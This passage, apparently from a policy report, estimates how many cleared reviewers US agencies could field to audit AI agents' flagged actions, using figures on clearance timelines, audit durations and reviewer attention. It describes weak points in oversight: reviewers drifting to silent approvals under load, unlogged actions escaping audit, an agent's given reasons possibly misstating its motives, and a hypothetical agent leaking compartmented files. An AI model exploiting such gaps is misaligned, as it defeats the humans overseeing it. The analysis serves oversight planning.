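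ODNI's tables do not show how many Top Secret holders are also eligible for SCI. The same tier of investigation supports both, so the overlap should be large. But many people with Top Secret access work on weapons, communications or military plans and don't need intelligence sources, so the low estimate of the share eligible for SCI is only half.

The share of people with the necessary skills is the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on what an agency will accept. The number of frequent GenAI.mil users, half a million, doesn't help, because using it every day doesn't qualify anyone to audit an agent. Many experienced system administrators and security analysts could spot a suspicious command in an agent's log, and if they all count, 5% is plausible. If reviewers must also understand how AI agents in particular go wrong, even 1% may be too high.

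People with technical skills often work in departments that serve many offices, and may know little about the content of the files they look after. This row of the table therefore assumes that between a fifth and a half of them know at least one mission, no matter which, well enough to judge whether an agent needed a particular document.

An agent with broad permissions may draw on several compartments in a single task, and its reviewer needs access to all of them. The 25% and 60% shares allow for many people like the analyst two desks away in the shipyard case.

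The last row converts the number of people into working time. Five percent of a 40-hour week is two hours, and 20% is a full day. This is the only row an agency could change by giving an order. If everyone who passed the earlier steps audited full time, there would be between 313 and 15,000 reviewers, but someone else would have to take over their current jobs.

The medium deployment from the earlier estimate, a headquarters with 3,750 flagged actions a day, would need 375 full-time reviewers at the invented office's pace of 50 audits per reviewer a week, or ten a day. The low result would supply less than a twentieth of them. The high result, 3,000 reviewers, would be enough for eight such headquarters, but only if every reviewer could work at any of them, which compartments prevent. The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, according to WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls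 the intelligence community* (2026). Dividing the 3,000 reviewers evenly among them would give each about 167 and leave none for the rest of the government.

The headcounts are poor, but the estimate depends more on the skill share. If the real headcount were a third lower than 1.25 million, the high result would fall from 3,000 to 2,000. Lowering the skill share from 5% to 1% would cut it from 3,000 to 600. A survey of who can read an agent's log would therefore improve the estimate far more than a better count of clearances.

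### Why the shares depend on each other

Suppose an agency wanted to replace the assumptions with data. It might look up what share of its cleared staff have technical skills, and what share it has admitted to a set of compartments, and then multiply the two. That gives the right answer only if the two qualifications are independent, so that knowing a person has one says nothing about whether they have the other. The rule that always holds is

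share with both = share with the first × share *of those people* who also have the second.

Multiplying the two percentages can give an estimate that is ten times too high or too low. Suppose one million people are eligible for SCI, of whom 50,000 (5%) have the skills and 20,000 (2%) are in a certain set of compartments. Multiplying 5% by 2% gives 0.1%, or 1,000 people with both. But if the compartments cover cyber operations, perhaps half of the people in them have the skills, and the true number would be 10,000. If they cover human spies, perhaps one in 200 does, and the true number would be 100. An agency that looked up only the totals of 50,000 and 20,000 could not tell these cases apart.

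Simple multiplication probably gives too low a number for cyber missions and too high a number for a subject like shipbuilding. It also probably overstates how much time reviewers have, because an office's best technical people are often needed by everyone else. Applying the general workforce's share of AI specialists to cleared people would give a number that is far too high, since AI specialists are probably less likely than other engineers to be able to get a clearance.

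Each share in the table applies only to the people left from the row above, which is meant to avoid the problem. This makes the arithmetic correct but doesn't improve the assumptions. To check them, an agency would need to know which qualifications each person has. This should be quite easy for one compartment, because the officials who run it already have a list of the people they have admitted and could ask which of them can follow an agent's log.

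### Citizenship and foreign ties

American AI research depends heavily on people from other countries, so the citizenship rule for SCI probably excludes a much larger share of AI experts than of accountants. If a company has 200 engineers who understand AI agents well and 80 of them are not citizens, it has at most 120 candidates before considering the other requirements.

Citizens may have foreign ties too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ODNI acknowledged in its report on 2015 that intelligence agencies were struggling to promptly clear people with rare or critical skills because they often had significant foreign associations. ODNI's example was language ability, but many engineers who studied or have family abroad must face the same delays.

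The 2017 figures support the same conclusion. According to ODNI, "foreign influence" was the most common single cause of delay in cases that took intelligence agencies more than a year. However, only about a third of those cases had a single cause, and the other 970 had several.

The ten intelligence agencies in the 2017 report rarely refused clearances outright, denying between 0% and 5.9% of their initial cases. These rates understate how many people the system turns away because, according to ODNI, some agencies drop unsuitable applicants before making a clearance decision. The rates also leave out everyone who never applied, including non-citizens who knew they had no chance and engineers who took another job instead of waiting.

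### Staff cuts and idle clearances

The government has also been losing people it had already cleared. The federal workforce shrank by 10.3% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). Pew's figures for the Army, Navy, Air Force and the rest of DoD add up to a fall from about 778,000 civilian employees to about 707,000, or 9%. Pew does not separate cleared staff or technical specialists from other employees, so the loss of potential reviewers could be larger or smaller.

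The cuts affected newer employees most. People with less than two years of federal service went from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3%, or from roughly 375,000 to 214,000, partly because the government hired less than half as many people as the year before. This probably matters for AI review because recent recruits seem the most likely to have trained on current AI systems, although they are also the least likely to know a mission in depth.

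Experienced people have also left. WXXI News reports that Steven Cash, who had held posts at the CIA, the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Department of Homeland Security, resigned at the start of President Trump's second term because he could not in good conscience work for him. GAO found that federal staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in a little over a year. Defense Daily reports that the agency's workload had meanwhile reached its highest level since the Cold War. An agency with fewer staff and more work will find it hard to release anyone for a day of audits each week.

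Replacing people takes time, partly because of clearances. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective hires at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were waiting for clearance. CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend government networks, was trying to rebuild after cuts the year before. Agencies like CISA will compete with DoD for the same security specialists.

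People who leave government don't immediately lose their eligibility for access to classified information. Some take cleared jobs with contractors, and the others remain eligible but no longer have access. The total number of eligible people is therefore a poor guide to the supply of reviewers, because it can hold steady or rise while agencies lose staff who used their clearances every day.

ClearanceJobs argues that the shortage of cleared workers is often a failure to match people who have clearances with jobs that need them. Kyzer wants a "Clearance Ready Reserve" to keep former clearance holders in touch with employers. ClearanceJobs is a job board with an obvious interest in this explanation, but it could well be right about many jobs, because more than 3 million people are eligible for access to classified information and don't currently have it.

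The reserve for AI review would be much smaller. In 2019, only 132,102 of the 1.3 million people without current access were eligible at Top Secret. Applying the table's shares for SCI eligibility and technical skill leaves about 660 to 5,300 of them. Many would have good jobs elsewhere, and all would need admission to the relevant compartments.

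## How fast can the supply of cleared reviewers grow?

Few people with unused clearances could audit an AI agent, so an agency that needs many more reviewers will mostly have to hire engineers and get them cleared. Top Secret eligibility now takes about five months for most federal cases and about eight for contractors, not counting the time needed to gain access to compartments and learn the job. Waits have fallen a lot since 2025, which brings reviewers in sooner, but team size still depends mainly on how many people the agency can recruit and keep.

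### From job offer to first audit

Suppose the office in the shipyard case offers a reviewing job to an engineer at an AI company, a US citizen who has never held a clearance. She can't apply for one herself, so the agency opens a case and asks her for a detailed account of her past. Mistakes in the paperwork cause fairly little delay. The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigators sent back 2.9% of submissions in April to June 2026, for faults such as missing fingerprints, and that correcting them took 12.5 days on average.

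The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the investigation, and adjudication follows. Officials regularly publish how long initiation (the paperwork stage), investigation, and adjudication take. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) defines end-to-end time as the time from the day the agency starts collecting information from the applicant to the recorded adjudication date.

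On that date she still can't open the three intercepted messages. An intelligence agency may want her to take a polygraph test, and the holder of the messages has to admit her to the compartment. The office also has to find her a seat in a secure room and teach her about submarines and the agent's tools. The end-to-end time doesn't include any of these steps. Four months is a reasonable guess for all of them, if the office starts some early.

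### What the published times measure

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), which GAO presented to Congress, reports that initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in January to March 2025, against a goal of 114, and that waits had been getting longer since fiscal 2022. The council's later figures show that the average peaked at 220 days in July to September 2025 and fell to 148 in January to March 2026. That is still about twice the council's stricter target of 75 days, and the council expected little change in the next quarter.

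Other figures in circulation seem to contradict these because they count different things:

| Period | Cases | Stages | Share of cases counted | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Top Secret, all agencies | All three | Fastest 90% | 206 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | High risk, all agencies | All three | Fastest 90% | 148 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | High risk, DCSA | Investigation | Fastest 90% | 90 |
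| Apr–Jun 2026 | High risk, DCSA | Investigation | Fastest 90% | 67 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | High risk, DCSA | Investigation | All | 82 |
| Mid-2026 | Top Secret, contractors | All three | All | 243 |

"High risk" is the council's name for the tier that includes Top Secret clearances. The "fastest 90%" measure comes from a standard Congress set in 2004, and leaves out the slowest 10% of cases. The council started reporting all cases in April to June 2026, and says the new figures look worse but are closer to reality.

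The two figures for that quarter imply that the slowest tenth of investigations averaged about seven months, not counting adjudication. If nine investigations average 67 days and all ten average 82, the tenth must have taken 820 − 603 = 217 days. AI engineers with foreign ties are probably more likely than most applicants to be in that slowest tenth.

It is also unclear whether investigations were still getting faster by the summer. The quarterly average fell from 90 to 67 days, or to 60 according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement. But the council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) put Top Secret investigations at 57 days by the end of March. If those figures are comparable, investigations slowed slightly in the spring.

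A slowdown would fit with the growing number of unfinished investigations. Overbaugh told a House committee in *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026) that DCSA had about 100,000 initial cases open in January 2026, an all-time low. For April to June, the council gives 121,000 in its main report and more than 152,000 in its supplement. It attributes the rise to alerts about people who are already cleared and to a surge of requests, including from the military, and warns that processing may slow.

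All of these averages are approximate, because GAO's doubts about the government's clearance data extend to processing times.

### Why contractors wait longer

If the engineer stays at her company and reviews the agent's work as a contractor, she will probably wait longer. ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA's initial Top Secret cases for contractors took an average of 243 days: 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. Secret cases for contractors took 197 days.

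Part of the gap between 243 and 148 days comes from the change of measure, as the DCSA official who presented the figures warned, but the change probably can't explain all of it. In the government-wide cases, subtracting the 90-day investigation from the 148-day total leaves roughly 58 days for initiation and adjudication. Contractor cases took 146 days for the same two stages. If slow cases alone raised the average from 58 to 146 days, the slowest tenth would have to average more than two and a half years in those stages.

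Most of the extra time seems to be in adjudication. The reason is less clear, but DCSA's adjudicators handle cases for both DoD and its contractors, so the surge in military hiring may be taking up their time.

A company that has never done classified work must first get a clearance of its own. According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a specific contract. The company then has 20 days to submit its ownership records, a declaration of foreign interests and a list of its key managers. DCSA also examines every parent company and private equity backer. OpenAI already has cleared engineers, so this stage will matter more for smaller firms, such as a startup that specializes in testing AI agents. The process could be especially slow for a startup with foreign investors.

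The agency could avoid some of the delay by hiring the engineer directly. The White House's June memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit technical AI staff. Even so, she would probably earn less than she did at an AI company.

### Starting work before the final decision

The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting start work before their full investigation is finished. They start on a preliminary determination, which rests on quick checks such as fingerprints and a form that raises no concerns. For high-risk positions, this determination took about 24 days in April to June 2026.

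That figure is a little suspicious because it is already well below the council's 45-day target for the end of fiscal 2028. Only about half of agencies had sent data in the previous quarter, and they don't all measure the time the same way.

A preliminary determination would let the engineer join the office within weeks, but would not alone let her read intercepted messages. The main benefit is that she could learn the agent's tools on unclassified logs while she waits. Earning a salary should also make her less likely to take another job. This is probably the most useful of the faster routes for an agency with enough unclassified work to keep new staff busy.

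### Transferring or retraining cleared staff

The quickest way to fill a reviewing job is to find someone who already has the clearance. According to the council, DCSA takes up to two days to authorize a transfer between parts of DoD at the same or a lower clearance level. The council can't yet give a comparable figure for the rest of the executive branch. Some moves take much longer. An unresolved alert about a cleared contractor can stop a move to a new contract or special access program, and companies told DCSA they have no reliable timeline for resolving these alerts.

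Transfers don't increase the number of cleared engineers. If the office recruits a reviewer from a missile program, that program loses an engineer. That may be a good trade for the government, but only a limited number of programs can spare anybody.

Training more of the staff who already hold clearances would add reviewers without new background investigations. The June memorandum ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff, covering the capabilities and limitations of current systems. But it is a general course for people who use AI, and learning to audit an agent's log would take much more training. Training therefore works best for cleared staff who already understand agents and only need admission to a compartment.

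### Automating the checks

DCSA also wants software to do more of the vetting. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a human. A separate service, eVetting, automatically adjudicates simple cases, which the council says gets people to work weeks faster. By mid-2026, 39 agencies used it, against a target of 68. The council's schedule called for full adoption by October, but only two agencies had joined in the latest quarter.

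AI engineers with foreign ties will rarely count as simple cases, but automation could still help them indirectly. The council expects it to give adjudicators more time for hard cases.

Much of this depends on National Background Investigation Services, the computer system DoD has been building since 2016. DoD first expected to finish it in 2019 and now plans to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. It spent $2.4 billion on this system and the older ones through fiscal 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. Czyz testified that the cost estimate is now reliable but the schedule is not, partly because the program hasn't identified which tasks would delay the finish if they ran late. Program officials replied that a plan identifying those tasks would misrepresent and constrain how their teams work. GAO's request for such a plan seems reasonable after seven years of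 missed dates. The wider vetting reform has also slipped, from the end of fiscal 2026 to the end of fiscal 2028.

Giving AI reviewers priority in clearance investigations could bring quicker results than new software. Overbaugh's statement lists 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in DCSA's caseload. Adding 200 reviewers would account for only about one in 700 of those, so investigating them first would hardly delay anyone else.

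### Limited access for non-citizens

The 1995 executive order on access to classified information lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a specific program or contract. The agency needs a compelling reason, and investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years. The person can't see anything more highly classified than the government could release to their home country.

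That last condition makes nationality matter a great deal. A British engineer might qualify to see much of the material that the United States shares with its closest allies, while a Chinese engineer would qualify for almost nothing. Neither could audit the copied messages in the shipyard case without a waiver of the citizenship rule for SCI. Limited access could bring in experts to review a Secret-level logistics agent, for example, but it will probably add few reviewers where the shortage is worst.

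### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The June memorandum also required the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), within 120 days (by October 3), to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. As of mid-November 2026, OPM does not appear to have announced that the reserve exists. It may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum only required it to start work.

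The White House describes the reserve's future members as top experts from outside government, and the memorandum says they will help "as needed". If OPM got them cleared in advance, an agency that found an AI agent behaving strangely could call in an expert the same week instead of waiting eight months. But the memorandum doesn't say that members will hold clearances, and the 1995 order's limit on numbers could hinder advance clearance. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and lists clearance timelines among its practical obstacles.

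Even a fully cleared reserve would be better suited to emergencies than to weekly audits. A member who works full time at an AI company can't easily spend a day each week in a secure room, and may not know the mission well enough to judge what an AI agent needed.

Small Wars Journal also describes an NSA arrangement that sounds more useful for steady work. Cleared AI specialists from Anthropic work inside the agency, where they help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure. The memorandum appears to extend this approach to other agencies. But a company's own staff may be too forgiving of its product.

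### A worked example

The headquarters in the earlier estimate would need 375 full-time reviewers to cover every flagged action. Suppose it starts with 100 reviewers and an empty hiring pipeline, then offers jobs to 50 engineers at the start of each year.

That is ambitious for one headquarters. US Tech Force, a federal program to recruit engineers, had brought in about 500 people across all agencies by mid-November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). An earlier program, the AI Talent Surge, hired around 250 people in the year starting in October 2023 (LawAI, *US Tech Force*).

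The other numbers are assumptions:

- An engineer takes a year to get from job offer to first audit. This combines the eight-month contractor average with four months for everything after adjudication.
- A fifth of the engineers drop out during that year. The council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting.
- Each year, 15% of the working reviewers leave.

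So 40 of every 50 engineers become reviewers, and

reviewers next year = 0.85 × reviewers this year + 40.

In the first year nobody new arrives, and the team shrinks from 100 to 85. The first 40 engineers then bring it up to 125. The table compares the team's size with agent use at two possible growth rates, with both starting at 100.

| Years from start | Reviewers | Agent use, growing 25% a year | Agent use, doubling every year |
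|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 200 |
| 2 | 146 | 156 | 400 |
| 3 | 164 | 195 | 800 |
| 4 | 180 | 244 | 1,600 |

The team grows more slowly each year because a larger team loses more people. It stops growing at about 267 reviewers, when the 15% who leave each year equal the 40 who arrive. So the headquarters would never reach the 375 reviewers it needed on the first day, even if the use of agents never increased.

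Cutting the wait from a year to six months would raise the number of working reviewers by fewer than 20 on average, because each group of 40 would start only half a year earlier. The limit would still be 267. If the shorter wait also halved the dropout rate, 45 engineers would start each year instead of 40, and the limit would rise to 300.

Keeping reviewers longer makes more difference. If 10% left each year instead of 15%, the limit would be 400 people, although the team would have only about 203 after four years. Two-year appointments would have the opposite effect, because an engineer who spends the first year getting cleared and trained has only one year left to audit.

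It is hard to say how fast agent use will grow on classified networks. The roughly twentyfold rise in DoD's generative AI users over about 20 months is a poor guide to later growth, since most of the department's staff have now tried generative AI. But each person can still hand more tasks to agents, and each agent can take more actions per task, so it seems plausible that agent use will double every year for a while.

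To keep pace with that, the headquarters would need to offer jobs to 144 engineers in the first year, 288 in the second and 575 in the third. The third-year figure is more than Tech Force had recruited for the entire government by mid-November.

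## How many AI actions can one expert review in a day?

The hiring estimates assumed that each reviewer completes ten audits a day. Timings from similar work suggest that a typical audit takes about 15 minutes, so a reviewer could complete 24 in six hours. A simple check might take five minutes and a hard one an hour. Nobody seems to have published timings of cleared reviewers auditing an AI agent, so these times come from people doing related jobs on unclassified material.

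### The steps of an audit

In the shipyard case, the reviewer starts by opening the record, which may be spread over separate systems with separate logins.

She reconstructs the task until she understands what the agent was doing when it copied the files. Then she checks whether the agent had the authority to copy them and whether doing so fit its purpose. She can mostly settle the first question from permission lists, but the second takes judgement.

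A reviewer who doesn't know the subject well enough has to consult a specialist with the same access. The conversation may be short, but finding the specialist can take much longer.

Finally, she records her verdict, what she examined and what she couldn't determine. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security teams, assumes a low-severity alert takes ten minutes: two to triage, five to analyze and three to document. Senior practitioners reviewed these figures, but nobody measured them. Still, it seems plausible that documentation takes almost a third of the time.

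Some audits need fewer steps. If the monitor flags an agent for opening a personnel file and the only question is whether its account had permission, the reviewer can check the account against a list in a few minutes. A code change takes longer because the reviewer has to read the new lines and the code around them, although running tests can answer part of the question. The reviewer can't run a test to decide whether the three messages belonged in the report.

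Reviewers can also disagree about much simpler questions. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), two people with AI research backgrounds independently judged whether agents' runs were normal, and agreed in 118 of 140 cases (84%). An agency that wants a second opinion on its hardest cases will need roughly twice the reviewer time for them.

### Timed reviews of AI agents

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how long an audit of flagged actions takes. AI models marked suspected errors in the records of customer-service and coding agents, and three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, checked the marks. The data scientists could see the whole record of each task, including what the agent did after the suspected error. They took about 20 minutes per customer-service record and 30 minutes per coding record.

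Those times are for a whole task, and a task could contain several flags. The 225 records had 1,131 flags, so review took a little over four minutes per flag if the annotators handled all of a record's flags in one sitting. They rejected 287 of the flags, about a quarter, as mistakes. Reviewers therefore also have to spend time on false alarms, which they can't dismiss until they understand the task.

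Reviewing every step of an AI agent's record can take about two hours. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked four people with expertise in software and log debugging to label each error in 148 agent records. Labeling took an average of 30 minutes for web-research records and 40 for software-repair records. Four rounds of verification, at 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 minutes for web research and 120 for software repair. Verification changed the labels on about 5% of steps in the records used to check agreement.

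The software records had about four times as many steps as the web-research records but took only a third longer to read. The tasks differed in other ways, but this fits the idea that much of a reviewer's work is understanding what the agent was trying to do, and that each further step takes less time to review after that.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two annotators each checked 20 records averaging about 155 actions and 286 factual claims. Once they had read a whole record, they needed only 10 to 20 seconds for each action or claim, but there were so many that a full pass took 75 to 150 minutes per record. An agency couldn't get through a day's flags at 10 seconds each if every flag came from a different task, because reviewers would have to read a new record for each one.

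Reviews were shorter in other studies that asked less of reviewers. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes checking each record from an industrial agent for invented information, with an AI model's assessment in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a soft limit of five minutes to decide whether an agent's finished work was correct. The limit was meant to fit the tasks into the session, so it doesn't show that five minutes is enough.

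Longer records are impractical to read in full. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The researchers had an AI model suggest where the errors were, and annotators checked those places. A cleared reviewer would usually have to work the same way, starting with the flagged passage and reading the messages around it.

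An audit on a classified network would probably take longer than any of these times. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators checked only the record, and the researchers acknowledge that checking other sources would add time. The shipyard reviewer has to open the messages and the folder's permission list, and may have to ask another office about them. Many agents now also take on longer tasks than those in these studies.

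### Security alerts

Security analysts do a similar job under more routine conditions. Software flags odd network activity, such as a login from an unusual place, and the analyst looks at what happened before and after to decide whether it was an attack. In a user study, *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Over half of the alerts in its sample were of a kind new to the organization, so past cases offered little help.

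*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) describes a typical window of one to five minutes per alert. This is the time analysts have when thousands of alerts arrive each day, and they may need more. Published times also measure different things. *From Hype to ROI* points out that industry figures mostly measure elapsed time, which includes waiting, rather than time spent working. An alert that sits in a queue for an hour and takes five minutes to check may be reported as taking either five minutes or just over an hour.

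Knowing the system makes a large difference to review time. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports on 12 weeks of alerts about Adobe's e-commerce services. Engineers who knew a service took an average of 18.4 minutes to triage an alert, while a central support team took 33.2 minutes and made less precise diagnoses. These alerts were about faults in the services, not attacks or leaks. But the comparison suggests that reviews could be slower and less accurate if an agency sends flags to a general review office because the people who know the mission are busy.

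Alert triage involves similar steps to an AI audit, and the 10-to-20-minute range is probably the best single guide to how long an audit takes. The main difference is in judging purpose. An analyst who finds that an outsider has stolen a password knows that something is wrong. The shipyard agent used its own account and permissions, so the reviewer has to work out whether there was a good reason for what it did.

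### Code review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change goes in. A common rule of thumb is to review 200 to 400 lines an hour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the median pull request had grown to 61 lines by April 2026. Reviewing 61 lines at that pace would take 9 to 18 minutes.

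In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one company told its engineers to double their output with AI. He and his colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

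These figures suggest a limit on careful review. The share of pull requests reviewed with comments fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with comments still grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers had other jobs and chose how much time to spend, so three a month isn't the most they could have done. But the extra pull requests seem to have led mostly to more approvals without comment.

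Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. The company's data don't show how long reviewers spent or how many defects they caught. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. The wait between first human review and merging was 20% longer for AI-written changes, but this is elapsed time, so it doesn't necessarily mean reviewers did 20% more work.

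The company is unusually keen on AI, and its results may not carry over to a defense agency, but the wider pattern also appears elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place.

Code review is a good model for auditing an agent that writes software, but a weaker one for auditing the shipyard copy, because a programmer reviewing a colleague's change can usually assume that the colleague meant well. An agency that counts verdicts per day should expect its reviewers to give the equivalent of silent approvals when the queue grows.

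### Declassification review

The government already has people with security clearances who read classified records in bulk. Before an agency releases old records, these reviewers look for anything that still needs protection, such as an informant's name. According to infoDOCKET (2017), agencies reviewed 102,172,703 pages in fiscal 2016 and declassified 43,943,600 of them.

That total doesn't come with a count of the reviewers. With 1,000 full-time reviewers, each would have had to review about 57 pages an hour, or about 28 if there were 2,000 reviewers. Either pace would be far too fast for an audit like the shipyard one.

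Even so, reviewers have long struggled to keep up. In its 2005 report on declassification, the Information Security Oversight Office counted 44 million pages reviewed in fiscal 2004 and estimated that another 155 million had to be reviewed by the end of 2006, or about 69 million a year. The problem has since shifted to electronic records, which are much easier to create than paper. Federal News Network's *Agencies with classified data seek automation to get ahead of digital records* reports that the office has repeatedly warned that agencies can't keep pace, and has called for more automation.

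Staff losses can make such queues worse. Officials who handle requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) do related work, since they decide which parts of a record the public may see. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (OGIS, 2026) found that full-time FOIA staff at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year while backlogs grew by 27%. Other factors, such as a rise in requests, may have contributed to the backlog growth.

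Declassification reviewers and AI auditors both need a clearance and some knowledge of the subject, and both may have to consult the agency that the information came from. But a declassification reviewer can often decide from the document alone, while the shipyard copy looks harmless until someone reads the log. A delayed declassification review may make a historian wait another year for a file. If an agent has put compartmented messages in an open folder, they stay exposed while the flag waits for review.

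### Audits of Section 702 searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages to and from Americans. The FBI can search these communications without a warrant, for example by using an American's email address (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025). After years of improper searches, a 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search the FBI identifies as being about an American.

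The Justice Department is supposed to check all of these searches. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports that 98.9% of the reviewed searches followed the rules. Just Security cites a reported total of 7,413 searches for 2025. If the same rate applied that year, about 82 of them broke the rules.

Checking every search is feasible partly because the FBI now runs far fewer of them. The Record gives totals of 2,964,643 for 2021, 119,383 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023. The Justice Department doesn't seem to publish how long an audit takes, but at 15 minutes each, auditing the 2021 searches would have taken about 410 people working full time for a year, compared with one person for the 2025 searches. The small office in the shipyard case would produce about 7,800 flagged actions a year, more than the FBI's reported total for 2025.

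The audits appear to have helped. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found that a rise in improper searches since about 2016 had reversed after several reforms, though the effect of auditing is hard to separate from that of the FBI's other changes. The office also found that the FBI's internal auditors partly duplicated the Justice Department's work. An agency with few cleared reviewers would want to avoid that, except where it seeks a second opinion.

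Just Security, which argues that these searches are unconstitutional, objects that the FBI did not track or audit one category of them, although the law required it to. The true total and compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. AI audits have the same weakness, because an agency can review every flagged action in its log and still know nothing about actions that were never logged.

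Of these comparisons, the Section 702 audits are closest in substance to the shipyard case. The auditor checks whether one recorded use of classified data was authorized and had a proper purpose. But FBI staff must write down their reasons before they search, and an auditor can question them afterwards. An agent can also give a reason, but it may not accurately explain why the agent acted. People who know they will lose access for improper searches also tend to be more careful, and it isn't clear that an agent would be.

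### From minutes to audits per day

The table divides three kinds of audit into steps. The totals draw on the timings above, but the minutes for each step are assumptions. The table allows six hours of auditing a day, on the assumption that the reviewer can stay attentive for that long. The rest of the day goes to meetings, handovers and getting in and out of the secure room.

| Step | Low: file-access check | Central: typical flagged action | High: intelligence judgement |
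|---|---|---|---|
| Open the record | 1 min | 1 min | 3 min |
| Reconstruct the task | 1 min | 4 min | 15 min |
| Check authority and purpose | 2 min | 6 min | 20 min |
| Consult a specialist | – | – | 12 min |
| Record the verdict | 1 min | 4 min | 10 min |
| Total | 5 min | 15 min | 60 min |
| Audits in six hours | 72 | 24 | 6 |

The central value of 15 minutes is in the middle of the range for high-severity security alerts and within the rule-of-thumb range for code review. In the timed reviews of AI agents, reviewers took about four minutes per flag when several flags shared a task, and 20 minutes or more when they had to learn a new task for one flag. The high value is the least certain. It starts from the 30 to 40 minutes that people took to read a coding agent's record, and adds time to read outside documents and consult a specialist. The specialist's own 12 minutes are additional.

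Real queues will contain all three kinds. If half of the flags take 5 minutes, 40% take 15 and 10% take an hour, the average is

0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 14.5 minutes,

or about 25 audits a day. The hour-long audits are only a tenth of the flags but use 41% of the time. If they made up 30% of the flags, with 40% taking 5 minutes and 30% taking 15, the average would rise to 24.5 minutes and the reviewer would complete fewer than 15 a day.

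For compartmented intelligence, 15 minutes is therefore more likely too short than too long. The earlier estimate of ten audits a day allows 36 minutes each, which would suit a reviewer who gets mostly difficult cases. At 15 minutes each, or 24 a day, the headquarters with 3,750 daily flags would need about 156 reviewers instead of 375, but only if most of those flags were much easier to judge than the shipyard copy.

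## How soon does a reviewer's attention decline?

The figure of 24 audits a day was based on a reviewer staying attentive for six hours, which is probably too generous. Research on people who watch for rare events supports roughly three to five hours of careful auditing in a shift, with regular breaks. The rarity of real problems may matter more than tiredness, because most flagged actions will be harmless and people who rarely find anything wrong become more likely to miss it.

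### Mackworth's clock

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a dial with a pointer that jumped forward about once a second. Rarely and at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, which the person watching had to report. Sessions typically lasted two hours.

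Detection performance dropped by about 10 to 15% within half an hour and fell little further after that. Psychologists call this decline during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on this decline in attention. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay special attention did nothing, so an agency shouldn't expect much from reminders.

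### Two ways to miss a harmful action

A reviewer may miss a harmful action because she can't tell it from a harmless one, or because she thinks her doubts about it are too weak to report. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

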